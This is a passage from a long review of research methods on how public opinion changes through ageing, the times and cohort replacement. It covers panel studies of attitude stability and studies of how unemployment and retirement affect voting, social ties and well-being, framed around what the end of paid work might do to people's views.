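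(α + v) × age + (π − v) × survey year + (γ + v) × birth year = α × age + π × survey year + γ × birth year

The number v cancels out of the sums α + π and π + γ, so researchers can estimate these sums from data, but not the separate slopes. The sum α + π is how fast a cohort's average changes from year to year. The sum π + γ is the difference between the average for people of a given age, such as 30-year-olds, in one year's survey and the average for people of that age in the next year's.

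Suppose the first sum is 0.2 and the second is 0.5. All three rows below then fit the data equally well.

| Age slope (α) | Period slope (π) | Cohort slope (γ) | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | Support grows with age and from cohort to cohort, and the times have no effect |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Support grows with the times and from cohort to cohort, and ageing has no effect |
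| −0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | The times raise support, ageing lowers it, and cohorts do not differ |

Firebaugh's two slopes would be 0.2 and 0.3 in every row. Interviewing more people, or even everyone, would not solve the problem. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would not solve it either, because they get older as the times change, so their average change still gives only α + π.

The problem affects only straight-line trends, so researchers can still identify bends and jumps. If support drops in every cohort in 2009 and recovers in 2012, neither ageing nor birth year can explain the swing.

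This limits what Hout's study can tell us about ageing. Hout left age out of the equations and checked for it indirectly, by testing whether cohorts followed different paths over time. They clearly did for only 25 of the 283 items, including retirement and marriage. But the test can detect an age effect only if the rate of change varies with age. If people drifted steadily in one direction as they aged, every cohort would move by the same amount each year, which would look like a period trend.

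### Narrowing the range with assumptions

A second article by Fosse and Winship, *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects* (2019), proposes settling for a range of answers. Researchers state what they are willing to assume about one or two of the slopes, then work out what the data imply about the rest.

In the example, suppose a researcher has good reason to think that neither ageing nor the times reduce support. Then α and π are both zero or more, and since they add up to 0.2, each lies between 0 and 0.2. The cohort slope is 0.5 − π, so it lies between 0.3 and 0.5. The researcher still doesn't know the exact split, but can conclude that the cohort slope is the largest of the three.

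Another researcher might assume that support neither rises with age nor falls from cohort to cohort. The period slope must then lie between 0.2 and 0.5, and the cohort slope between 0 and 0.3. If support falls with age by more than 0.05 points a year, the period slope is larger than the cohort slope. The two researchers could reach opposite conclusions about replacement from the same data, but their readers can see which assumption they disagree about. The data also rule out some assumptions. The age and period slopes can't both be negative, for example, because they add up to 0.2.

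Assumptions about the shape of an effect can narrow the range further. Fosse and Winship analysed arrests of American men for homicide between 1980 and 2012. They first assumed that arrest rates rise with age until the early twenties and then fall. On the scale they used, this put the cohort slope between about −1.5 and 1.4, so they couldn't tell whether it was positive or negative. They then also assumed that the times did not steadily reduce arrests from the early 1980s to the early 1990s, when crack cocaine was spreading. This narrowed the range to between −1.5 and −0.7, which means arrest rates fell from one cohort to the next.

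Fosse and Winship stress that researchers can't use the data to verify such assumptions, so the results are only as good as the theory behind the assumptions. Criminologists know a fair amount about how offending changes with age, but researchers have much less evidence about how aging from 40 to 60 changes people's views on, say, a basic income.

### Methods that pick a single answer

Several popular methods give one estimate for each effect without requiring researchers to state such assumptions. One of them, the intrinsic estimator, selects the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients from all those that fit the data equally well. As Fosse and Winship explain, Luo and other critics object that the result depends on how researchers code the data.

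The actual method estimates a coefficient for each age group, period and cohort, but a version with only three slopes shows the difficulty. If the age and period slopes add up to 0.2, and the period and cohort slopes add up to 0.5, the slopes with the smallest sum of squares are −0.03 for age, 0.23 for period and 0.27 for cohort. If the researcher counts births in steps of two years instead of one, the cohort slope per step is twice as large. It then adds more to the sum of squares, so minimizing that sum shrinks it more. Converted back to single years, the slopes become −0.17 for age, 0.37 for period and 0.13 for cohort, so the cohort slope is about half what it was, although the respondents and their answers are the same.

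Supporters of the intrinsic estimator point out that it has good statistical properties, such as low sampling error. But Yang and Land, two of its leading advocates, acknowledge that it is not meant to recover the slopes that the data cannot determine. Fosse and Winship suggest a version that is less sensitive to coding, but they see no reason to expect that it would find the true effects either.

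Clark, Chick and colleagues instead used hierarchical models, which fit a curve for age and treat each period and cohort as a random departure from the average. These models usually make the cohort slope close to zero, apparently because datasets typically have more cohorts than periods. When Fosse and Winship applied one to GSS data on party affiliation, trust in others and vocabulary, the cohort estimates went up and down but had no overall slope for any of the three.

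Clark, Chick and colleagues might therefore have found only a small role for cohorts even if generational replacement had been moving opinion steadily for 24 years. The surges of worry in 2008 and during the pandemic are safer findings because they are sudden changes rather than gradual trends. The comparison of men with women also depends less on how the model divides up the trend.

### Measuring causes instead of dates

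In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to the Identification of Age–Period–Cohort Models* (2008), Winship and Harding treat age as a stand-in for changes in people's roles, such as marriage, employment and retirement, period as a stand-in for events such as wars and recessions, and cohort as a stand-in for influences such as schooling. These causes are easier to separate than age, period and cohort themselves, since two people born in the same year can have different amounts of schooling. If researchers can measure every route by which at least one of the three affects an opinion, they can estimate the total effects of all three. They can also test the model by checking whether adding age, period and cohort back improves the fit, which would mean that they had missed a cause.

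Winship and Harding modelled how age, survey year and birth cohort affect whether people agree that public officials don't care much what people like them think. Their data came from 1,705 married white American men aged 29 to 56, interviewed in six presidential election years between 1956 and 1980. A simple model with one cause each for the effects of age, year and cohort failed their statistical test. A fuller model passed. It included education, church attendance, employment, the unemployment rate, cohort size, the Watergate scandal and whether the president was a Republican.

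Men born in 1936–39 and interviewed in 1976 were more alienated than men born in 1908–11 and interviewed in 1960, by 0.75 on the model's scale. Period effects added 0.89 to the difference and age added 0.01. Cohort effects subtracted 0.16, mainly because the later-born men had more education.

Passing the test does not prove that a model includes the right causes. Winship and Harding coded only 1956 and 1960 as years with a Republican president, although Gerald Ford, a Republican, was in office in 1976. They coded 1976 and 1980 as the years after Watergate. Together, the two variables divide the six elections into three consecutive pairs. The results show that alienation rose from each pair to the next, but the Vietnam War or anything else that happened in between could have contributed to this.

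The men with jobs felt slightly less ignored than the men without, but the estimate (−0.19, with a standard error of 0.17) is too imprecise to rule out no difference. The unemployment rate for American men ranged from 1.8% to 5.8% in those six years, so being out of work was unusual and often temporary. The study therefore can't show whether people would feel ignored if nobody's work were needed.

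### How the end of work would appear in these surveys

Generational replacement may have caused much of the change in surveys since the 1970s partly because nothing in those decades gave adults of all ages a strong reason to reconsider their views at the same time. There were recessions, but most people kept their jobs. The end of work could therefore change views within cohorts much more than those surveys suggest.

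If the loss of work shifted the views of every age group by the same amount, that would be a period effect. Surveys shortly before and after a sudden loss of work would show this clearly, because neither ageing nor replacement can make people of all ages shift in the same year. If work disappeared gradually over twenty years, the change would look more like a straight line, and researchers would need assumptions to separate it from the effects of ageing and replacement.

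The end of work could also create a cohort effect, as women's suffrage did, if people of some ages responded more strongly and the difference lasted. Fienberg and Mason, cited by Hout, describe cohort effects as a special kind of interaction between age and period. Young American women may be a recent example. Their identification as liberal rose most between 2017 and 2024, according to Gallup, but this will be a cohort effect only if they remain distinctive as they get older.

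Suppose adult life lasts from 18 to 78, all cohorts are the same size, and the end of work raises support for some policy by 20 points among people under 30 and by 5 points among everyone else. People under 30 are a fifth of adults, so average support immediately rises by 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points. If everyone keeps their new view, and people who come of age later share the view of those who were under 30, the rise reaches 15.5 points after 30 years and 20 points after 48. Dividing the total by source would count 8 points as within-cohort change and 12 as cohort replacement, although the end of work caused all 20.

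Later cohorts might respond differently. Perhaps the under-30s changed their answers so much because they had trained for careers that then vanished, and people who never expected a career will resemble the older group instead. In that case, the rise would stay at 8 points for 48 years and then shrink to 5 as those who had been under 30 die. First-year surveys would give the same results in both cases, so researchers would have to wait to survey people who grew up after the end of work, or find out why the young had responded so strongly.

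Age effects may be the least reliable guide to what happens when people no longer work. Some of the changes in people's views between 25 and 70 may come from starting a career, earning more and retiring. If nobody has a career, those changes may not happen, or may happen for other reasons and at other ages.

Forecasters don't need to know the separate slopes as long as the trends continue, because all three rows of the earlier table give the same prediction. But suppose the age slope came entirely from working life and disappeared when people no longer worked, while the other two slopes stayed the same. If a cohort's support had been rising by 0.2 points a year, it would then stop changing if the first row was correct, keep rising at the same rate if the second was, and rise by 0.5 points a year if the third was.

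## Studies that follow the same people: how often adults change for good

Repeated cross-sections can show that a cohort's average opinion has changed, but not which members changed their minds or whether they later changed back. Panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, can in principle show both. The main difficulty is that people often give a different answer the second time without having changed their minds, sometimes because they make up an opinion on the spot about something they have never considered. With only two interviews, researchers can't separate this noise from real change, because both produce two different answers. A third interview helps because it shows whether the new answer lasted.

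### What a third answer can tell us

The settled dispositions and active updating models differ over what happens to an influence once the interview is over:

- Settled dispositions: answer = personal baseline + passing influences
- Active updating: answer = previous answer + new influences

If a news story raises someone's answer in 2008, the first model predicts that the effect will be gone by 2010. In the second model, the higher answer becomes the starting point for 2010.

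Suppose Ana rates her support for a guaranteed income from 0 to 10 in a survey every two years. She answers 4 the first time and 8 the second. The active updating model predicts that she will answer 8 the third time. The settled dispositions model predicts 6, the average of her two answers, because either one could have been unusual for her.

At the third interview Ana says 8 and Ben says 4. Ana seems to have changed her mind, while Ben's second answer looks like a blip. But Ana may have favoured a guaranteed income all along and had an off day at the first interview, so choosing between the models takes answers from many people. If a thousand people went from 4 to 8, and those are the only answers anyone gives, the settled dispositions model predicts that about 500 will say 8 the third time, while the active updating model predicts that nearly all will.

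Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, put both predictions into one equation:

expected third answer = α + φβ × second answer + (1 − φ)β × first answer

Here the intercept α is the same for everyone, and β measures how well the first two answers together predict the third. β is 0 if people answer at random and approaches 1 if they answer very consistently. The weight φ (phi) divides the predictive power between the two earlier answers. If φ is 1, the first answer adds nothing once we know the second, which means that changes last. If φ is one half, the first answer predicts the third as well as the second does, as we would expect if people vary around a stable baseline.

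If α is 0 and β is 1, the equation predicts 4 + 4φ for people like Ana and Ben, which is 8 if φ is 1 and 6 if φ is 0.5. If 750 of the thousand still say 8 and the rest return to 4, their average is 7, so φ is 0.75.

### Results from 183 questions

Kiley and Vaisey applied the equation to 183 GSS items on attitudes, beliefs and behaviour. They used three overlapping panels from between 2006 and 2014 that each interviewed the same adults three times over four years. For 75 items (41%), the statistical test selected a model with φ fixed at 0.5, so there was no evidence of lasting change. Most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6.

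One item was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Its φ of 0.62 was higher than for three-quarters of the items. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes were noise, about 129 of the 257 would give the new answer again at the third interview. But 147 did, and Kiley and Vaisey take the extra 18, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change.

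That subtraction underestimates how many people changed. If x people changed for good and half of the others repeated their new answer by chance, then x + (257 − x)/2 = 147, so x is 37, or 1.6% of the sample. Kiley and Vaisey estimated lasting change at below 1% of the sample for most items and no more than 5% for any. Even if those figures were doubled, lasting change over two years would still be uncommon.

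A low φ means that lasting changes are small compared with the noise in people's answers, either because few people change or because many change slightly. Suppose people's true positions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 points. Between interviews, everyone's position shifts permanently, some up and some down, with a standard deviation of 6 points, and each answer also includes noise with a standard deviation of 14 points. The active updating model is then true of everybody, but φ is only 0.56, whereas without the noise it would be 1. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that measurement error pulls φ towards one half.

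### Who changes, and on which subjects

If the impressionable-years hypothesis is right, lasting changes should be concentrated among young adults. Other researchers think openness to change declines gradually throughout life, or returns in old age. Kiley and Vaisey tested for age differences by letting φ differ between people above and below a cut-off age, and tried every cut-off from 20 to 45.

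Age made no consistent difference on 86 of the 108 items with some evidence of updating. Younger people updated more on 14, including trust in other people and whether respondents called themselves liberal or conservative. Neither of these two showed any evidence of updating after age 30. Older people updated more on the remaining eight. One of these asked whether ageing parents should live with their children, a question people may not seriously consider until their own parents need help.

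The impressionable-years hypothesis therefore works well for political identity but is a poor general rule. The GSS interviews only adults, so it can't show how much people change before 18. Most views on abortion and gender roles may already have settled by then.

The three items with the most evidence of lasting change were confidence in the executive branch of the federal government, confidence in banks, and whether respondents thought they could find a good job. In each case, the subject of the question had itself changed. In the panel that began in 2008, a new president took office between the first two interviews, and φ for confidence in the executive was 0.95. In the panel that ran from 2010 to 2014, entirely under Barack Obama, it was 0.57. The Great Recession probably explains the other two. People can revise their opinion of their job prospects without revising their values, so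 we can learn little from these results about whether values would change if jobs disappeared.

Changes in public behaviour were more likely to last than changes in private opinion. Someone who starts going to church meets people who expect to see them there the following week, whereas a new view on government spending has no such support. Answers to all six questions on gay rights also showed lasting change, at a time when leading politicians were publicly changing their positions. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that prolonged public attention can lead adults to reconsider views they would otherwise have kept, but that only a few issues at a time can get that much attention.

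Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the test with a different statistical method. Answers four years apart should resemble each other as closely as answers two years apart if people have settled dispositions, but less closely if they actively update their views. They tested the 183 items separately in each panel, which gave 536 sets of data. Of these, 71% favoured settled dispositions, 16% favoured active updating, and the rest were inconclusive.

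| Subject | Share of datasets favouring each model |
|---|---|
| Social trust | 91% settled dispositions |
| Gender | 89% settled dispositions |
| Civil liberties | 86% settled dispositions |
| Religious behaviour | 50% active updating |
| Social behaviour | 41% active updating |

The evidence favoured active updating in all three panels for only three items: reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun at home. The gun item is a useful check on the method, because a gun someone buys stays in the house until they get rid of it. But for 58 items, the evidence favoured settled dispositions in at least one panel and active updating in another, so results for individual items are less reliable than the overall pattern.

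Both studies used the same interviews. Their agreement suggests that the result doesn't depend on the choice of statistical method, but it can't show whether the result holds in other countries or over longer periods.

### Longer panels find slow change

Lersch (2023) tested both in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, using 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar traits from six long-running panels in Australia, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the United States. Some of the panels had followed people for decades. In Lersch's model, each person starts from their own position and follows their own straight line over time, with noise around it. An early experience can therefore keep changing someone's views for years, as when childhood affects a person's ideas about family life once they have children.

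In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues report that 297 of the 428 measures fitted Lersch's model best and 112 fitted settled dispositions best. None fitted active updating, as Kiley and Vaisey had defined it, best, and the other 19 were inconclusive. The changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. On a 100-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 20, that is 1.4 points a decade, or 7 points over fifty years for someone who keeps moving in the same direction.

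Lersch concludes that people change persistently over their lives, though much less than they differ from one another. People's paths also vary more within younger cohorts. If that continues, a cohort's average will become a poorer guide to what its members are doing.

A rate of lasting change that a three-interview panel can barely detect over four years can still add up over an adult life. On the abortion question, 1.6% of people changed for good. If everyone had the same 1.6% chance of a lasting change every two years, 28% would have changed at least once after forty years. The true figure could be much lower, since the same few people may do most of the changing.

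### Measuring how much change matters

Kiley later worked with Edelmann and others on a measure that could reconcile these findings. They argue that the earlier studies amounted to a "tournament of models", in which each item counted as a win for change or for stability. With a large sample or a long panel, an item can count as a win for change even if people change only slightly on it, so the number of wins is a poor measure of how much people change.

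Their measure uses Lersch's model to divide the variation in answers into three parts: lasting differences between people, each person's change along their own line, and noise. They leave out the noise and calculate

ω = change within people ÷ (change within people + differences between people)

If differences between people account for 60% of the variation, change within people for 6% and noise for 34%, then ω (omega) is 6 ÷ 66, or about 0.09.

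Across 609 items from seven surveys in five countries, the median ω was 0.094 and the highest was 0.26. About 6% of items scored above 0.20, mostly questions about particular leaders and parties, life satisfaction or personal finances. Items on religious identity, gender roles and civil liberties scored very low. ω also differs between items that the tournament put in the same category. Kiley and Vaisey found updating in Americans' confidence in both the press and religious leaders, but ω is 0.164 for the press and 0.049 for religious leaders.

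On more than 80% of the GSS items, change within people mattered less for college graduates than for everyone else. For whether people identify as liberal or conservative, ω was almost four times as high among those without a degree. College may settle people's views, or the people who go to college may already have more settled ones. The least educated might be the most likely to reconsider their politics if work ended, although the GSS panels can't be used to test this.

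Both camps can accept the findings that most attitudes change a little and that most differences between adults were there when the panel began. But a low ω is weaker evidence about early life than it might seem. If someone changed their mind at 35 and joined a panel at 50, ω counts the resulting view as a stable difference, just as if it dated from childhood. Edelmann and colleagues also found that ω usually rises when they follow the same question for longer, as it should if people keep changing.

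### Many small changes or a few large ones

Measures like ω describe a whole sample, so they can't show how the change is distributed among its members. Keskintürk and colleagues illustrate this with American opinion on marijuana. About 35% of adults supported legalisation in 2006, and nearly 60% supported it within ten years. Some of the increase came from panel members who changed their answers, but this could mean that most people became slightly more favourable or that a minority switched sides completely.

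The researchers ran a million simulations of the panels, varying how many people changed, how far they moved, in which direction, and how reliably they answered. They kept the 911 simulations that best matched the real pattern of individual answers. In most of these, the people who changed mostly became more favourable, with a median share of 82%. But the number of people who changed varied widely, because simulations in which many people moved a short way fitted as well as those in which a few people moved a long way.

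This is partly because the question allowed only yes or no. Someone who drifts from mild opposition to mild support gives the same two answers as a passionate convert. Noise in the answers makes the problem worse. Keskintürk and colleagues also generated data in which they knew who had really changed, then tried to identify those people from their answers alone. They identified 43% of them in the marijuana case, 36% in a similar exercise on abortion, and 61% in a third exercise, based on a panel that interviewed people 17 times about spending on immigration control. More interviews and more reliable questions both make it easier to identify who changed.

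Average support for taxing the owners of machines could rise because a minority became passionate supporters or because the whole population warmed slightly to the idea. The passionate minority would probably be more willing to organise for the tax, so the difference could matter politically.

### What sets off a lasting change

If adults changed mainly because their circumstances did, their views should shift after major life events. *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk 2024) looked for such shifts in four panel surveys from Britain, Germany and Switzerland. It covered 40 political measures and six events: marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement. It compared how people's answers changed after an event with how answers changed over the same years among similar people who hadn't experienced it. This removes changes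 that affected everyone, such as those caused by an election.

The median effect was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 240 combinations of event and measure, 43 showed a statistically significant effect. We would expect about 12 by chance, so some of the effects are probably real, but even among these 43 the median was only 0.03. Unemployment and retirement had little effect on the average answer.

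Starting a first job was the main exception. Answers to two questions about immigration and foreigners moved by 0.08 to 0.10, and trust in other people fell. The effects were largest among those who started work unusually young, which may mean that growing up, rather than the job, caused them. If work itself was the cause, people who never had a job would miss one of the few ordinary events that seem to shift adults' political views.

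An average effect near zero could also hide people moving in opposite directions, as Keskintürk acknowledges. *Rising Educational Divides in Attitudes* (Kratz, 2025) shows that groups can follow quite different paths. The study followed 60,400 people in Germany between 1999 and 2020 and compared each person's concern about immigration with their own average. Concern began to rise at 17 among people with low or medium education, but not until about 40 among university graduates. The gap therefore opened mainly between 17 and 40, after which the groups moved roughly in parallel.

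The gap also grew from one cohort to the next. At age 35, the education gap in the chance of being very concerned was about 15 percentage points among people born between 1962 and 1974, and about 30 points among those born later. When Kratz pooled the cohorts, the gap seemed to close in old age, but only because the oldest people belonged to cohorts in which it had always been small.

The gap between education groups keeps widening until 40, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that views settle by 25 or 30. Kratz suggests that people with less education face growing disadvantages in income and status, and come to see immigrants as competitors. The study shows who changed and at what age, but it doesn't directly test this explanation or show what caused the change. However, Kratz's earlier work found that starting work widened the gap, which fits with Keskintürk's study, where first jobs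 were the exception.

### Stability in ordinary times

These panels covered some turbulent years, including the Great Recession, but employers needed human labour throughout. Edelmann and colleagues say their conclusion that change plays a small role holds only if the years they studied were typical. Vaisey and Kiley warn that settled attitudes could still change for good if circumstances changed, and the few lasting changes they detected seemed to follow major public events.

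The methods could also miss the effects of such a shock. Suppose work ends between the first and second interviews, and everyone's support for a guaranteed income rises permanently by 20 points. Because the shift is the same for everyone, the intercept α absorbs it and φ does not change. The method would detect the change only if some people moved more than others. Marijuana may be a milder case of the same problem. Kiley and Vaisey found little updating on legalisation and attributed the trend mainly to cohort replacement, although support also rose among the people they followed.

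Lersch's model allows for a shared trend, so ω would include the 20 points, but like Firebaugh's method it would show a sudden jump as a gradual slope. Keskintürk's comparison would fail if everyone lost their work together, because there would be nobody similar who had kept theirs.

The panels also don't show why adults' views are so stable. Early experience may have fixed them for good, or adults may keep the same views because they keep the same kinds of jobs, friends and sources of news, in which case their views could shift if those changed. Both explanations predict stability in ordinary times. Individual job loss is a weak test between them, because someone who loses a job usually still has employed friends and neighbours, and still lives in a society that expects adults to work. The end of work would change all of this together, so places where everyone's economic life changed at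 once, such as East Germany, are a closer comparison than any of these panels.

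## Natural experiments on individuals who leave work: unemployment and retirement

Neither losing a job nor retiring had much effect on people's average political opinions in Keskintürk's study of life events. Effects on behaviour are easier to find. Young people who become unemployed tend to vote less afterwards, while Australians who retire at the pension age see more of their friends and do more in their communities. Since neither group has a job, comparing them can help separate the effects of not working from those of poverty, shame or youth.

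Simply comparing people who have jobs with people who don't would be misleading. *From Layoffs to Ballot Boxes* (Grøtting, 2024) reports a 25% gap in turnout between employed and unemployed people in Norway's 2019 local elections. But the two groups differ in schooling, income and much else, and many of the unemployed may never have voted much. Researchers need to estimate what the same people would have done if they had stayed in work.

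### Unemployment and voting

One common method, fixed effects, compares each person with themselves at another time. Suppose turnout falls from 70% to 68% among people who lose a job and rises from 78% to 81% among people who keep theirs. Turnout in the first group fell by 2 points when we would have expected it to rise by 3, so the estimated effect of losing a job is −5 points. The 8-point gap at the start doesn't affect the estimate, and neither do fixed traits such as upbringing. But the method can't rule out something that changes along with the job, such as an illness that stops someone from both working and voting.

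In *Doubly disadvantaged*, Azzollini (2023) applied this method to 11,375 people aged 18 to 65 in two linked British panels that ran from 1991 to 2020. Anyone who became unemployed during the study counted as having an unemployment "scar" from then on, even if they soon found another job. The first spell of unemployment reduced turnout by about two percentage points (about 5% of the standard deviation, which was 43 points).

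The effect was much larger among the young. It was 21% of a standard deviation, or about nine points, at age 20 and was no longer detectable after 35. Those who first became unemployed before 35 were still voting less up to five years later. Azzollini also matched people who had been unemployed with similar people who had not. The estimated fall was 8 points at ages 18 to 25 and 2.6 points at ages 36 to 55, so unemployment in middle age may reduce voting too. There was no clear effect at ages 56 to 65.

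The difference between younger and older people may arise because young people's political habits are still forming, which is the usual explanation, or because the cohorts differ. Nearly everyone who was 20 during the study was born after 1970, and nearly everyone who was 50 was born before then. Comparing people with themselves over time removes differences in how often each cohort votes, but the cohorts could still differ in how strongly they respond to unemployment.

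Emmenegger, Marx and Schraff (2017), in *Off to a bad start*, found a similar pattern in German panel data. Unemployment slowed the growth of political interest in early adulthood but had no effect later in life. People who had been unemployed early on were also less interested and less active in politics in the long term. Emmenegger and colleagues argue that a workplace provides skills and contacts that matter for political involvement mainly while people are young.

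Swedish evidence supports the idea that colleagues affect whether people vote. Österman and Brännlund, whose results Azzollini summarises, found that unemployment reduced turnout only among people up to about age 39. Turnout fell less among those whose former colleagues voted at a high rate, perhaps because they had already picked up the habit of voting.

The effect of unemployment may also depend on how many other people are out of work. Azzollini (2021), in *The scar effects of unemployment on electoral participation*, used surveys from 26 European countries between 2008 and 2016. People who had experienced long-term unemployment were 9% less likely to vote than people who had not, and the difference was as much as 13% in regions where unemployment was low. This may be because joblessness is more shameful or isolating when few others share it. However, the surveys did not follow the same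 people over time, and people who go without work for a long time where jobs are plentiful may be unusual in other ways that also keep them from voting.

The Norwegian results contradict the rest. In a master's thesis that used national registers, Grøtting found that the same person was 2.1 percentage points more likely to vote when unemployed in the month of an election. Earlier unemployment also raised turnout slightly, but this effect disappeared after two years. Unemployed people have more free time and more at stake in what the government does, which could explain the rise.

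It is harder to explain why Norway would differ from Sweden. This may be partly because Grøtting had monthly records, which show whether someone was out of work at the time of the election or only earlier in the year. The evidence that early unemployment discourages voting is fairly good for Britain, Germany and Sweden, but the effect isn't universal.

### Retirement at the pension age

People often choose when to retire, and those in poor health or with busy social lives may choose differently from others. Researchers therefore compare people just under and just over the age at which they qualify for a pension or have to stop working. The two groups are much alike, but the older one is more likely to have retired. Since people age gradually, retirement is the most likely cause of any sudden change in their social lives at that age.

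Only some people retire because they have reached the age in question, so researchers scale up the change they see:

effect of retirement = jump in the outcome ÷ jump in the share of people who are retired

In a Chinese study, trust in strangers falls by about 0.49 points on a 10-point scale at the legal retirement age, and the share of people retired rises by about 31 percentage points. Dividing 0.49 by 0.31 gives an average fall of about 1.6 points among people who retire because of the rule. The estimate does not apply to people who had already retired because of illness or who carry on working.

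Atalay, Staneva and Zhu (2026), in *Integration or Isolation?*, combined this design with fixed effects, using an Australian panel of 9,171 people aged 50 to 75 interviewed between 2006 and 2022. They added up answers to 12 questions about how often people did things such as chatting with neighbours, serving on a club's committee, taking part in a union or political party, or contacting a local politician. Retirement raised the total by about half a standard deviation, or roughly four points on a scale from 12 to 72. People strengthened their close relationships and widened their circle, but their trust in others did not change.

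Reaching the pension age made people 14 percentage points more likely to be retired, so this large effect applies to only about one in seven people in the sample. Most of them probably retired voluntarily, and they were more likely than the rest to be immigrants, to be single and to have received income support. With fixed effects alone, which cover everyone who retired for any reason, the gain was only 0.07 standard deviations. That figure may be too low, since some people retire because their lives are already getting worse, but it suggests that retirement may do much less for the average person.

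Clark and Zhu (2023), in *Taking Back Control?*, used the same panel and pension rules to study how much control people feel they have over their lives. The survey asked whether they agreed with statements such as "I have little control over the things that happen to me". Retirement raised their sense of control by 0.57 standard deviations. Losing a job seems to lower it. Clark and Zhu cite a German study by Preuss and Hennecke, which found that people who lost their jobs when a plant closed felt less in control while unemployed, and that their sense of control recovered once they found new work.

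Australians can work for as long as they like, but until 2025 most formal-sector employees in Chinese cities had to retire at 60 if they were men, and at 50 or 55 if they were women. *Retirement and Social Capital* (Xue, Ye and Rocco, 2026) studied how this affected bridging ties, which connect people to those outside their own circle, and bonding ties, which connect them to family and others they are already close to.

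Retirement weakened people's connections outside the family (bridging ties) and strengthened those within it (bonding ties). Trust in strangers fell by 0.68 standard deviations. Membership of organisations fell by a similar amount, though this estimate is less certain. Closeness to parents and children rose by 0.64 standard deviations, and how often people helped them rose by 1.00. These changes were concentrated among men, and none of the measures changed significantly for women.

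The two countries' results conflict less than they seem to. The Chinese data cover membership of bodies such as trade unions and the Communist Party, which people often join through their workplace, so some of the decline may be almost automatic. The Australian data cover activities that anyone with more free time can take up. But this difference in measures doesn't explain why trust fell in China and stayed the same in Australia. Compulsory retirement may be part of the reason, and Chinese men may have depended more on work to meet people.

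### Jahoda's theory of what a job provides

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda developed the best-known explanation of why unemployment hurts people even when they have enough to live on. It grew partly out of her research in Marienthal, an Austrian village that lost its only large employer in the Depression. Jahoda called pay the manifest function of a job, because it is the reason people usually give for working. She thought a job also has five latent functions, which are unintended but still meet basic needs:

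- Time structure: working hours divide up the day, the week and the year.
- Social contact: people regularly meet others from outside their family.
- Collective purpose: they contribute to something larger than themselves and feel useful.
- Status: other people respect them for having a job.
- Activity: someone else sets them goals, which keeps them from being idle.

Jahoda accepted that hobbies or volunteering could provide some of these things, but thought they could rarely replace a job. If she was right, retirees should lack much the same things as unemployed people do.

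Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* by combining the results of 46 studies covering about 48,000 participants. The table shows how many standard deviations below employed people each group scored.

| Function | Unemployed people | Retired people |
|---|---|---|
| Social contact | 0.39 | 1.05 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.56 |
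| Status | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| All latent functions combined | 0.61 | 0.70 |

Retirees' overall shortfall was about as large as unemployed people's, but they lacked different things. They had much less contact and activity than employed people but almost as much status, and they were much better off financially than the unemployed.

Retirees may be content without much of what a job provides partly because the functions they lack most, social contact and activity, are the weakest predictors of mental health. When Paul and colleagues used all six functions to predict mental health, money had the largest weight (0.20), followed by collective purpose (0.16), time structure (0.15), status (0.13), social contact (0.05) and activity (0.03). Together, the six explained only 19% of the variation in mental health.

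The table seems to contradict the Australian finding that people become more sociable when they retire, but the Australian study is better evidence on what retirement itself does, at least for the people it covers. Paul and colleagues compared retirees with employed people, who are usually younger, and did not follow anyone into retirement. A retired person of 75 may see fewer people than a worker of 40 because friends have died or moved away.

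There is also some evidence that people can find the latent functions outside a job. The review *Which theory is best?* describes Ian Miles's study of unemployed men in Brighton, which found that well-being was closely linked to their access to all five functions. Some of the men may have felt better because they had found other ways to keep busy and meet people, but men who already felt better may also have found this easier to do.

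### Income, stigma, legitimacy and age

People who retire without having a job to leave provide a sharper test of these explanations. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, followed 696 Germans who retired after long-term unemployment and about 2,100 who retired from a job. On a scale from 0 to 10, the unemployed group's average life satisfaction rose from 6.12 in the year before retirement to 6.47 just afterwards, while the other group's stayed at about 7.2.

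The unemployed group had no job before or after, and their incomes rose by only about 6%. Hetschko and colleagues argue that what changed was society's expectations of them, because people of working age are expected to have a job but pensioners are not.

Most of Jahoda's theory can't explain this improvement, because retirement gave these people no new colleagues, timetable or tasks. It may have given them status, and the table shows that unemployed and retired people differ most in status. Status therefore seems to depend at least partly on whether others think you have a good reason not to work.

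The improvement may also have come from relief at having a secure income, since a pension is more secure than unemployment benefit and nobody has to look for work to keep it. The researchers controlled for income and for whether people had been looking for a job, but not for this relief. The gain was clearest among men, while women with no history of long unemployment hardly benefited.

Other studies also suggest that stigma matters. Hetschko and colleagues review research from Britain, Germany, Australia and South Africa that found a narrower gap in life satisfaction between employed and unemployed people where unemployment is higher. In Switzerland, Stutzer and Lalive used local votes in a referendum on cutting unemployment benefits to measure the strength of belief in the duty to work. They found a smaller gap in life satisfaction where that belief was weaker.

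A lack of money clearly contributes to the harm of unemployment, since it was the strongest predictor of mental health in the combined studies. But more money probably doesn't explain most of what the unemployed Germans gained by retiring. Trials that give people cash unconditionally test the effect of income more directly.

Having an accepted reason not to work does not protect people from every loss either. Chinese men retired at an age set by law, so there was presumably little shame in it, yet their trust in strangers fell. An accepted reason may preserve people's standing without replacing the contact with strangers they had through their jobs.

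Age is harder to rule out as an explanation, because unemployment reduces turnout mainly among young adults, while the retirement studies cover people over 50. In Britain, unemployment had no clear effect on turnout among people aged 56 to 65, so older people may keep voting whether they retire or lose their jobs. Age is less likely to explain the German comparison, because both groups were about 60 and the change happened within a year.

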